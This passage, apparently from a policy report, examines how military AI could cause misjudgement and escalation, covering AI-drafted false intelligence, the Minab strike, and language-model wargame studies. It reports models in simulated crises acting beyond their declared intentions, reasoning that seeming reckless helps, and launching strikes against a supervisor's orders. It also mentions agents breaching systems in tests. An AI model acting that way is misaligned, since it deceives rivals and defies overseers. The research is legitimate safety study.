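AI can also cause governments to misjudge each other even when neither cares who leads in AI. Armed forces mostly use AI in decision-support systems, which gather information, analyse it or recommend an action, and leave the decision to a person. That person is a safeguard, but a commander usually acts on a written report without seeing the evidence behind it.

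### From raw data to a command decision

Intelligence reports begin as raw data, such as satellite pictures, intercepted messages and shipping records. Software can search far more of this data than people can. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Jing'an, a Chinese company, claims to have followed more than 100 American warships by cross-checking ship and flight data for a few days. US officials doubt that such companies can penetrate the military's stealth communications, but still find their rise concerning. Raw data can be old, incomplete or planted by an enemy, and processing it faster does not correct these flaws.

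AI can make mistakes when analysts use it to interpret data. Image-recognition software may mistake a fuel lorry for a missile launcher. A language model can also hallucinate, inventing a detail that appears in none of its sources and writing it as fluently as a true one. If the model combines several sources in one answer, the reader may think the sources agree when only a bad inference connects them.

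Next, someone drafts the report. Analysts should state how confident they are and where each claim comes from, but a model that turns rough notes into formal prose can drop a qualifier such as "possibly". Even an accurate rewrite can mislead, because readers associate the standard format with hours of human checking that may not have happened.

Once the report circulates, it reaches people who cannot open the original files. If it contains a mistake, other offices may repeat the mistake in their own reports, and a commander who reads three of these may believe that three independent sources have confirmed it.

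Automation bias can affect every stage, but it is most dangerous when a commander has little time. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence system classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew trusted the system and shot the jet down, killing both men aboard.

A more accurate tool can lead to more false reports if reviewers check its work less carefully. Suppose analysts working by hand misidentify 40 cargoes in every 1,000, and reviewers catch 90 percent of the mistakes, leaving 4 false reports. A new AI tool makes only 20 mistakes per 1,000, but the reviewers trust it and catch just 60 percent, leaving 8. If the tool also lets the office write five times as many reports, the number of false reports rises to 40, and the same reviewers have a fifth as much time for each report.

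### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarises CNN's account of how an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report, then circulated it within the military.

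The military prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and discovered that the analyst had used a chatbot, which had got the cargo wrong. The military called off the operation.

This account depends on anonymous sources, and some parts have more support than others. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's wording at length. Four people described the plan to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two, along with another source, said aircraft were in the air. Only one person called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

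Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) reports that neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, the Hawaii headquarters that supplied the intelligence, answered CNN's questions. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately reply to the news agency AFP, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

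CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The cargo matters because many industrial parts have both civilian and nuclear uses. A tired analyst might have made the same mistake if the ship was carrying such parts, but the mistake would be much harder to explain if it was carrying something like rice.

People have made a similar mistake without AI. In 1993 US intelligence officials wrongly believed that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. The US Navy followed it for weeks, until an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. It is therefore unclear whether the 2026 misidentification passes the means test, which requires that people with older tools would have avoided the error.

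AI's part in the drafting is clearer. Schuler notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like ordinary intelligence work. An analyst without AI could have written up a bad guess in the same format, but it would have taken longer, and the analyst might have noticed how little evidence there was.

People also made mistakes. The analyst did not check the chatbot's answer well enough to find the error, and readers apparently could not tell that AI had produced it. Commanders sent up aircraft before anyone had properly re-examined the evidence. The organisation had made these mistakes more likely. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, the Pentagon's AI strategy aims to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading models, while different parts of the government follow different safety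 standards. CNN found no single standard for verifying what the models produce.

A boarding was much less certain to lead to war than the anonymous source suggested. The *Yinhe* dispute ended without fighting, as did the 2001 crisis over the American EP-3 surveillance plane. But an armed boarding during a war would have been more dangerous than following a ship, especially if the crew had resisted. The Americans would then have had to explain why they had found no nuclear components, and Chinese officials who remembered the *Yinhe* might well have taken the explanation for a pretext. Boarding the ship would most likely have been inadvertent escalation.

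In *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), Shen Yi of Fudan University calls for ways to stop technical failures from becoming security crises, and says that China and the United States could create them without sharing algorithms or military models. Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, recommends checking information against several sources. That is good advice, but the chatbot had already combined several sources, so someone has to go back to the originals and check whether each one supports the claim.

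Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for investigations by inspectors general, who look into wrongdoing and failures in US government departments. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that they also want to know whether the military has kept other serious AI targeting failures from the public. One near miss cannot show how common these errors are, because armed forces seldom publicise the mistakes they catch and may never recognise others.

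### The Minab school strike

The senators' letter also concerns an American strike in which nobody caught the error in time. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, the strike hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran. It killed more than 165 people, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). About 120 of the dead were children, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

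American forces were using Maven, a system from the data company Palantir that combines intelligence and helps staff choose targets. Newsweek reports that it helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages one every 86 seconds, although many people worked at the same time and may have prepared some of the targets long before.

Accounts of AI's role differ. The senators cite public reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data. US officials quoted in the press blame old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

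The role of Anthropic's Claude model is even less clear. Desmarais (2026) described media reports in March that the US military had used Claude in operations against leaders in Venezuela and Iran. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time of the Minab strike. The Next Web reported in June that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. Amodei added that a human makes the final decision.

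Palantir could be right about its software, and the officials could also be right that people relied on it too much. If a database wrongly lists a school as a military site, targeting software can work as intended and still recommend attacking the school. The Pentagon's investigation might settle the matter, but Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that the Pentagon had not released its findings by July, when lawmakers demanded them.

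Old data contributed to a similar disaster long before Maven. In May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. CIA officers had chosen the wrong building, and the databases meant to catch such errors still listed the embassy's previous address. The United States apologised, but many people in China never accepted that the bombing was an accident.

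Iranian officials call the Minab strike a war crime, while the United States says it never intentionally targets civilians, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Senators demand Pentagon release Iran school strike investigation findings*. If AI lets an army hit more targets in a day and its error rate stays the same, the army will have more mistaken strikes to explain to people who have little reason to believe it.

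### How a technical failure could lead to escalation

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, has examined how AI failures could cause accidental, inadvertent or deliberate escalation.

Accidental escalation could follow if a state attacked a rival's AI systems, or used AI in an attack, and caused failures it had not foreseen. For example, hackers trying to blind an air-defence network might instead cause it to fire at an airliner. Inadvertent escalation could follow if an insecure, badly trained or misused system gave decision-makers false information, as happened with the Chinese ship.

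Finding a fault in military software during a crisis could make a government desperate enough to escalate deliberately, even though finding faults is usually good. Suppose a government discovers that someone has tampered with its targeting software and no longer knows which of its weapons will work. If it also expects a war within days, it may decide to attack while it can still trust the rest of its arsenal.

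Johnson starts from three causes of inadvertent escalation that the political scientist Barry Posen identified: the security dilemma, the confusion of combat (the "fog of war"), and military strategies that favour attack. In Johnson's account, a rival may see conventional weapons as a threat to its nuclear forces even if their owner acquired them for defence. The owner does not see the weapons as threatening, so it mistakes the rival's aggressive reaction for unprovoked hostility. Fast-moving operations leave both sides less time to clear up the misunderstanding.

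Johnson also describes a paradox in which an army that depends on digital networks has a great advantage while they work but is in serious trouble if they fail. This weakens crisis stability, because the enemy has reason to attack the networks early and the army has reason to strike before that happens.

*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of CSET, reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and found that defence experts in China also doubt whether military AI is trustworthy and worry that its failures could cause unwanted escalation. This is mildly reassuring, because officers who distrust a system are more likely to check it. But journal articles are weak evidence of how commanders would behave under pressure.

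CSET recommends that armed forces set standards for each use of AI, including measures of the system's confidence and ways to detect tampering. It also recommends limiting AI to narrow questions that suit it and leaving people to interpret a rival's intentions. That limit might not have prevented the ship incident, since identifying a ship's cargo is a narrow question. CSET's advice to involve senior decision-makers in testing seems more useful in that case, because a commander who had watched a chatbot fail in a test might have asked how the analyst identified the cargo before sending up any aircraft.

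### AI in nuclear warning and command

The United States, China, Britain and France have said they will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions. But AI could affect much of what happens before a leader decides whether to launch.

| Task | What AI could do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Tell missile launches from other sources of heat | Report an attack that is not happening, or miss a real one |
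| Attack assessment | Estimate the size and targets of an attack | Make a limited strike look like an attempt to disarm the country |
| Planning | Draft and rank possible responses | Leave out a cautious option |
| Communications | Send orders around damaged links | Delay an order or send it to the wrong unit |
| Tracking | Look for a rival's submarines and mobile launchers | Persuade leaders that a disarming strike would work |

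A leader might have about ten minutes to respond to a warning. A leader who has sole authority to launch but sees only one assessment and three options has less control than the formal rules suggest.

Warning of an attack is an especially hard problem for AI because real attacks are rare. A system that assessed its sensor data once a minute and gave a false alarm only once in a million assessments would give one about every two years. Its designers could not train or test it on real nuclear attacks on their country, because there have been none.

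An independent second sensor makes a false alarm much less likely. If satellites and ground radars each gave a false alarm once in a million assessments, and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong at the same time only once in a trillion assessments. That protection would largely disappear if one AI model interpreted both sets of data and made the same mistake with each.

Horowitz notes that parts of nuclear command have been automated since the 1960s. By most accounts, a Soviet system called Perimeter would alert the General Staff if it detected a nuclear attack. If nobody answered, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that transmitted the order to attack. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. In the United States, a person had to start the process, and machines then carried the launch order to the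 forces.

Horowitz argues that a state's willingness to take risks with nuclear AI depends mainly on whether it trusts its ability to retaliate. A government that fears losing its whole arsenal in a first strike has more reason to automate than one that is sure some of its missiles would survive and can wait for a person to check an alarm. AI that hunts submarines could therefore make a rival fear for its second-strike forces and tempt it to rely on faster but less reliable warning systems.

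### Whether AI could correct misperception

Human judgment is too unreliable to defend at all costs. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. The ship's computer system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Software that flagged the contradiction might have saved the people on board.

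Better intelligence can also prevent the disagreements that make war likely in Fearon's model. AI analysis could do this by bringing two governments' estimates of the odds of winning close enough together for a deal to be possible, even if the estimates still differed.

Some evidence suggests that AI helps with intelligence work. Fortune (2024) reports that Rhombus Power, an American contractor, used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months in advance, with 80 percent certainty. One correct forecast is weak evidence, because a system that predicts many wars will sometimes be right. A fair test would also count its false alarms. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, said in August 2026 that faster AI analysis has allowed special forces to carry out missions they could not have carried out years ago. Defense One's *AI-enabled deception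 threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026) also reports his warning that simple AI tools are undermining leaders' confidence in digital information.

Horowitz expects the balance of risks to change over time. When a technology is new, people may overestimate it and stop looking for errors. Later they may trust it too little, even though it has improved. With enough experience, their trust should match how well the technology works, and automation bias should decline. He also suggests that uncertainty about AI could make armed forces more careful.

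This is plausible for a tool whose users soon find out when it is wrong, but intelligence analysts often do not find out. If the military decides not to stop a suspicious ship, for example, nobody may ever learn what it was carrying.

Armed forces are also replacing their tools quickly, so experience with one model may be a poor guide to the next. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted an unnamed official in August as saying that the Pentagon had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. Some in the military are uncomfortable with this pace, and AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) reports that some top officers have urged caution.

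### The CSIS crisis games

The best experimental evidence against the idea that AI makes crises more dangerous comes from *Algorithmic Stability*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In 2023, CSIS researchers ran two tabletop exercises with 29 people who each had at least ten years' experience in national security.

The players advised Green State, a nuclear power with a treaty ally, Orange State. Orange was in a maritime dispute with Purple State, which also had nuclear weapons. The researchers invented the countries to reduce the influence of players' opinions about real ones. They randomly assigned the players to two groups and gave both the same information, except that only one group knew how far Purple had adopted AI.

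Purple escalated in every round, whatever the players did. In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. In the second, Purple fired cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing Orange personnel and four Green military advisers. The players recommended military responses and chose which part of Purple's military network to disrupt, such as its sensors or communications. In the third, Purple used conventional weapons against Green's early-warning radars, satellites and bomber bases, and threatened to use nuclear weapons. The players again recommended military responses.

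The first round produced no statistically significant difference between the groups, and more than 60 percent of the players in each group combined several kinds of response. Over the whole exercise, the researchers found that AI had no observable effect on the players' strategy, but they expected AI to change what states attack. Disabling a rival's AI could help in a conventional war, but a rival that could no longer see what was happening might fear a nuclear attack and use its own weapons.

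In the discussions, players who knew about Purple's AI also worried that its automated warning systems might mistake extra surveillance for preparations to attack, though they thought direct communication could reduce the risk. Players who did not know about the AI sought more diplomatic contact and thought both sides would be safer if they understood each other's AI.

The sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect. If the players were split about evenly between the two groups and chose independently, a test could reliably detect a difference if 30 percent of one group and 80 percent of the other chose a military response. If the true figures were 40 and 60 percent, the test would miss the difference about four times in five.

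CSIS also argues that an algorithm trained on past events would not readily predict that a war was about to start, because wars are rare. This may be true of a well-designed forecasting system. But the analyst's chatbot reported a ship carrying parts for nuclear weapons, even though such ships are also rare.

The games tested how people respond to a rival's AI but not how they use their own. No player had to decide, with aircraft already on their way, whether to believe a confident report from a chatbot. CSIS itself thinks the way people use algorithms under crisis pressure is probably a bigger danger than AI analysis as such.

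## Language models in simulated crises

People made every choice in the CSIS games. Other researchers have given the choices to language models to find out whether software that might advise a government tends to escalate. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 launched nuclear weapons in nearly every run of one experiment but almost never chose to use them in another, so the design of an experiment can matter at least as much as the model.

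### How the experiments work

A researcher writes a scenario, such as a border dispute between two nuclear powers, and tells the model which government it leads or advises. The model picks from a menu of actions that might range from peace talks to a nuclear strike. Some tests end after that choice. In longer games, a program works out the consequences, reports them to each side and prompts each side for its next move.

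Researchers then score the actions. One scheme gives −2 for a peace move and 60 for a nuclear strike, so 30 peace moves cancel out one strike. Because a single rare event can raise the average so much, it also helps to know how often each kind of action occurred.

Language models produce text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. The same prompt can lead to a blockade in one run and a ceasefire in the next. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five on average, a researcher will probably not see it in a single run and has about a one in three chance of not seeing it in five. More runs give a more precise estimate, but only for that model, prompt and scenario.

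### The 2024 studies

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes games in which a single language model ran all eight nations in a simulated world for 14 turns. The researchers compared five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Each turn, a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27. Some games began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no conflict.

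All five models escalated, most of them even from the peaceful start. The nations tended to build up their arms, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained on human ratings of its answers, escalated the most. A policy brief by the same researchers, *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), takes this as a sign of how much such training matters.

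*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts, who worked in 48 teams to advise the US president during a simulated stand-off between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. In the second of two moves, an American AI weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same scenario, with 80 games for each set-up. The models chose from the same 21 actions as the experts, usually after writing out an imaginary discussion among six team members.

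GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the human teams did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. All three models were more likely than people to hold fire unless fired upon. But GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the researchers added the president's priorities, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation.

The simulated team members hardly ever disagreed, and describing them all as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. This is a serious weakness in a tool for anticipating a rival. A planner who asked such a model to play a cautious foreign leadership and then a reckless one might get much the same answer, and conclude that personalities did not matter.

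These models are now old, but greater capability alone did not improve their successors' behavior, and better reasoning did not remove the problem. According to Fujimoto and Benz, Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models in 2025 and found that some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

### Payne's nuclear crises

The most widely reported experiment is Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two invented nuclear powers through 21 crises lasting 329 turns in total. One power had better technology and more nuclear weapons, and the other had a larger army. Each turn, the model on each side assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move and declared an intention. Both sides then acted at the same time, and their actions did not have to match their declarations. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender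 to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

The table shows how often each model reached the upper steps of this ladder, as a share of its games.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Strategic nuclear threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% (one game, by choice) |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% (two games, both by accident) |

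Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of the games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gave the same figure for nuclear signalling, which includes alerts and threats. Payne's paper reports that both sides signalled in 95 percent of games and that, also in 95 percent, at least one side reached the step for tactical nuclear use or a higher one.

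The second figure may overstate actual nuclear use, because two of the steps above tactical use are only threats, one of them to destroy major cities. Payne mentions three cases in which such a threat did not have its full effect on territory, which under the rules means that nobody had yet used a nuclear weapon. Some of the 20 games behind the figure may therefore have involved extreme threats but no nuclear attack.

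#### Deception and misjudgement

Claude and GPT-5.2 acted as they had declared in over 70 percent of their moves, and Gemini did so in half. At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its declarations 84 percent of the time, but around the nuclear threshold, 70 percent of its actions went further than it had declared. A rival that relied on Claude's early record would have underestimated how far it would escalate.

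Payne told Axios that he was surprised by how easily the models grasped deception. But the game's design encouraged deception, because each side chose a declaration and an action separately and was shown how well the other side's actions had matched its declarations. The design also made honest warnings nearly useless, because, according to Payne's detailed description of a turn, a rival saw a declaration only after both sides had acted.

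In one game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns and then, on the 19th, declared a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes and chose exactly that. A random accident turned it into a full strategic attack, which became all-out nuclear war. Gemini could not see the declaration in time and had forecast a conventional offensive because GPT-5.2 had so often done less than it declared. Payne presents this as a model exploiting its reputation for restraint, but GPT-5.2 had declared the strikes it chose, and it did not choose the full strategic attack. A working hotline might have prevented Gemini's miscalculation.

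Nuclear threats seldom made the other side back down. After 268 nuclear-level actions, the opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

#### Deadlines, accidents and rewards

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between scenarios. In games without a deadline, it reached the tactical step 17 percent of the time and lost every game against another model. In games with a deadline, it reached that step every time and won 75 percent of them. Payne suggests that training had given it a preference for restraint, which the prospect of certain defeat could overcome.

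The deadline may not be the only cause, because those scenarios were also more frightening. In one, the models read that whoever struck first would "likely survive and dominate" and that success required nuclear action. In another, they read that all options had to be considered when the alternative was national annihilation. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. Running the same scenarios with and without a deadline would do so.

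The accident rule also complicates the results. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the program would raise it by one to three steps, and only that model would learn that this was an accident. The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* counts 46 accidents and objects that Payne's totals mix them with the models' own choices. The objection is fair, especially for all-out war, where accidents account for two of the three cases. The models' responses to accidents are still informative. They could have explained the mistake in a public statement, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini each wrote at least once in their private reasoning that appearing reckless could be useful.

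No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming", but the game's rules explain much of it. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so a concession usually moved a player closer to defeat. One side's gain was also always the other's loss, so the game had none of the settlements that both sides prefer to war in Fearon's bargaining model. The results are therefore little evidence of whether the models would have found such a settlement if one had existed.

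### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested more situations in less depth. The team, from CSIS and the data company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They turned these into 9,514 prompts by putting different real countries in the decision-maker's place and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each prompt five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

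In the escalation scenarios, a model could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use either conventional or nuclear force. Every model chose to use nuclear force in under 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Threats were much more common. Nuclear threats and nuclear use together made up 8 percent of answers from ERNIE 4.5 and 23 percent from GLM-4.7. Both models are Chinese, so country of origin does not explain the difference between them.

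The answers were also unstable. A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 percent it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once could receive advice to threaten nuclear war that the same model would not repeat if asked again. Consistency did not guarantee caution, since Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers but also chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9 percent.

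Across all models, the share of nuclear options was 31 percent when the prompt asked what North Korea should do and about 10 percent when it asked about the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. But a model that exaggerated North Korea's readiness to make nuclear threats could mislead an American analyst about a real crisis. The benchmark can't show whether the models do this, because it has no expert answers to compare with theirs.

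Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike significantly raised the share of nuclear options for three of the eight models. The largest increase was 8.3 percentage points, for DeepSeek-V3.2.

A model that shows restraint in one kind of decision may not show it in another. Claude was among the least forceful models in decisions about escalation, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the seven other models.

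### Simple ways to reduce escalation

If small changes to a prompt can make a model more aggressive, other changes might make it less aggressive. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested this by rerunning the peaceful-start version of Rivera and colleagues' game with Mistral-7B, a small model whose developer had given it little safety training. They ran ten games with each change.

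| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Adding a short summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Asking the model to weigh its aims against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Asking the model to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

The nations took about six nuclear actions over ten games without any changes, and none with the de-escalation prompt. That prompt, a few dozen words that any user could write, had more effect than a summary of the research. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

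One small model in one scenario is too little evidence for that conclusion. A lower score is also not always better, since the game does not measure whether a nation achieved its aims. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 was the most restrained model, and its rivals took advantage of it. A government needs advice that avoids needless escalation without inviting an attack, and a model told to look for ways to de-escalate might simply give in more often. Lowering the temperature makes a model's answers more alike, so if its most likely answer is bad, the model will give that answer more often.

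If a short instruction can make a model less aggressive, a frightened or hawkish staff could just as easily make it more aggressive, perhaps without realising it.

### Why the results differ

Two further experiments help show how much the results depend on experimental design. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the final move of a board game in which only their side had nuclear weapons. In the prompt, Touchent told the models that the leadership expected to win and that retaliation was impossible, and did not mention civilians. Touchent ran each version 30 times.

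In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe three wargames they ran at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The AI players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list.

| Experiment | What the model does | Goal | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | Chooses one of 30 actions each turn | Protect vital interests in a contest for territory | Tactical step or higher in 95% of games |
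| Jensen and colleagues | Chooses one of five options, once | Recommend a course of action | Under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | Chooses a level from 0 to 10, once | Win | 93–100% of runs for GPT-5.2 |
| League and Dawson | Writes its own moves over several turns | Chosen by the players, then set for one side | None until one side had a set goal |

The first three experiments all included GPT-5.2, so the large differences in its results cannot be due to a change of model. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 also launched far more often in Touchent's game than in the benchmark.

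Some of the gap comes from counting different things. Payne counted games, each of which gave the two sides about 31 chances to use nuclear weapons, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. If each choice carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, 47 percent of games with 31 choices would include it. For 95 percent of games to include it, the chance per choice would have to be about 9 percent. The models still appear more willing to use nuclear weapons in Payne's games, but the difference is much smaller than the gap between the two headline figures.

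The players' goals probably matter too. In League and Dawson's first two games, the players chose their own aims and found ways out of the crisis, even after one side, Red, received new tactical nuclear weapons. In the third, they told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the crisis turned nuclear. They ran each game only a few times and cannot tell whether the set goal or the free-form moves explain the difference from Payne's results.

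Multiple-choice prompts can distort a model's answers by leaving out the option it would otherwise recommend. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 19 percent of answers about escalation and in 14 of 24 answers about arms control. All 14 proposed cooperation with conditions. A model that answers no to arms control may therefore recommend it with conditions if the prompt allows that answer.

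Touchent's launch rates are high partly because launching guaranteed victory and the game described no deaths, so a model had to supply its own reason to hold back. The rates also varied with language. In the version where its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to the English prompt to do all reasoning in English raised the rate to 93 percent, while an instruction to reason in Japanese gave a rate of 37 percent.

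*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) had models respond to a simulated US–China crisis in their own words. According to Jensen and colleagues, running the same prompt again could change a model's decision, even without rewording.

There is little evidence that models have become steadily more predictable. In an earlier benchmark by Jensen and another team, which Elbaum and Panter describe, models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. In the 2026 benchmark, models playing the United States chose the lowest share of nuclear options. The two tests used different models, scenarios and measures, any of which could explain the reversal.

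### From a simulated crisis to a real one

No state appears to let a language model decide on war, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of nuclear weapons. The more plausible danger is that a model will draft the options a person chooses from. Chatbots have already helped to write intelligence reports, and a model that tends to recommend threats might give a commander three options that are all threats, with none for backing down.

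A game is good evidence of this danger only if a model's leaning in an invented crisis also appears in a military system with its own instructions and documents, the leaning affects what officials read, and the officials follow it. The first condition is doubtful, given how much a few words can change the results. The main experiments provide little evidence about the second, because the models choose options rather than draft them, and none about the third, because no official takes part in the decision.

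Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object to treating these games as evidence about human wars. They argue that wargames exist to study human judgement, and that a game between models yields data only about models. They are right that such games can't forecast how Washington and Beijing would behave without AI. But if officials come to rely on models for advice, the models' behaviour will influence what governments do.

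Panda and Reddie also offer a reason to take the leaning toward escalation seriously. Much of the public writing on nuclear strategy is about threats and resolve, and far less explains how to accept a limited defeat or end a nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private. A model trained on the public record may learn the exaggerated threats but not the private doubts. This would affect what it drafts as well as what it chooses, although nobody has yet shown that it causes the escalation in these games.

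Leo Keay argues in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, that abstract scenarios such as Payne's reveal little about real escalation. He instead uses specific scenarios, including a war over Taiwan in 2030 and a conflict in 2035 between the United States, China and Russia. He gives a model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, makes it weigh escalation against restraint, and runs each scenario hundreds of times under varying conditions.

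In these simulations, a state that used nuclear weapons first usually did so when it was about to lose a regional conventional war, not when its survival was at stake. Nuclear use was mostly limited, and the war often ended in stalemate or bargaining. Keay reached similar conclusions from tabletop exercises with people.

Specific scenarios are an improvement, because a planner can check whether the forces and aims make sense. But giving the model lessons from wargames makes its agreement with human exercises less impressive, since it may be repeating those lessons. League and Dawson saw something similar in a set of Napoleonic games, where their AI France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever the situation. A fairer test would compare the model's results with exercises it hadn't seen.

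### A more informative experiment

League and Dawson propose a good first step, testing one fixed version of a model in one scenario and varying only whether the model chooses from a menu and whether it has a set goal. This would be cheap, since 100 runs of each of the four combinations would give researchers about a four in five chance of detecting a change that doubled the rate of nuclear use from 10 to 20 percent. The scenario should include settlements that leave both sides better off than war, and the game should report accidents separately from choices.

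A test of a language model in a simulated crisis should count two kinds of failure, escalating when the rival means no harm and holding back when the rival is about to attack. Researchers could write pairs of scenarios with nearly identical warning signs, one leading to an attack and the other to a harmless exercise, and check whether the model requests the information that would distinguish them.

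The most useful experiment would have experienced officials play through the same simulated crisis, either without AI or with a model set up as their own organisation would use it. Researchers would compare how often the groups with and without AI escalated, how long they took to decide and whether they contacted the other side first. For some of the groups with AI, researchers could remove the ceasefire proposal from the model's list of options and see how many people noticed it was missing.

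## AI in cyber operations

Researchers controlled what the models could do in the simulated crises, but in 2026 AI agents broke into real computer systems, some for people linked to a state and others during company tests that went wrong. Governments can easily misread cyber operations even without AI, and AI makes them harder to interpret. But states have seldom answered a cyberattack with military force, and AI can help defenders as well as attackers.

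### Why intrusions are easy to misread

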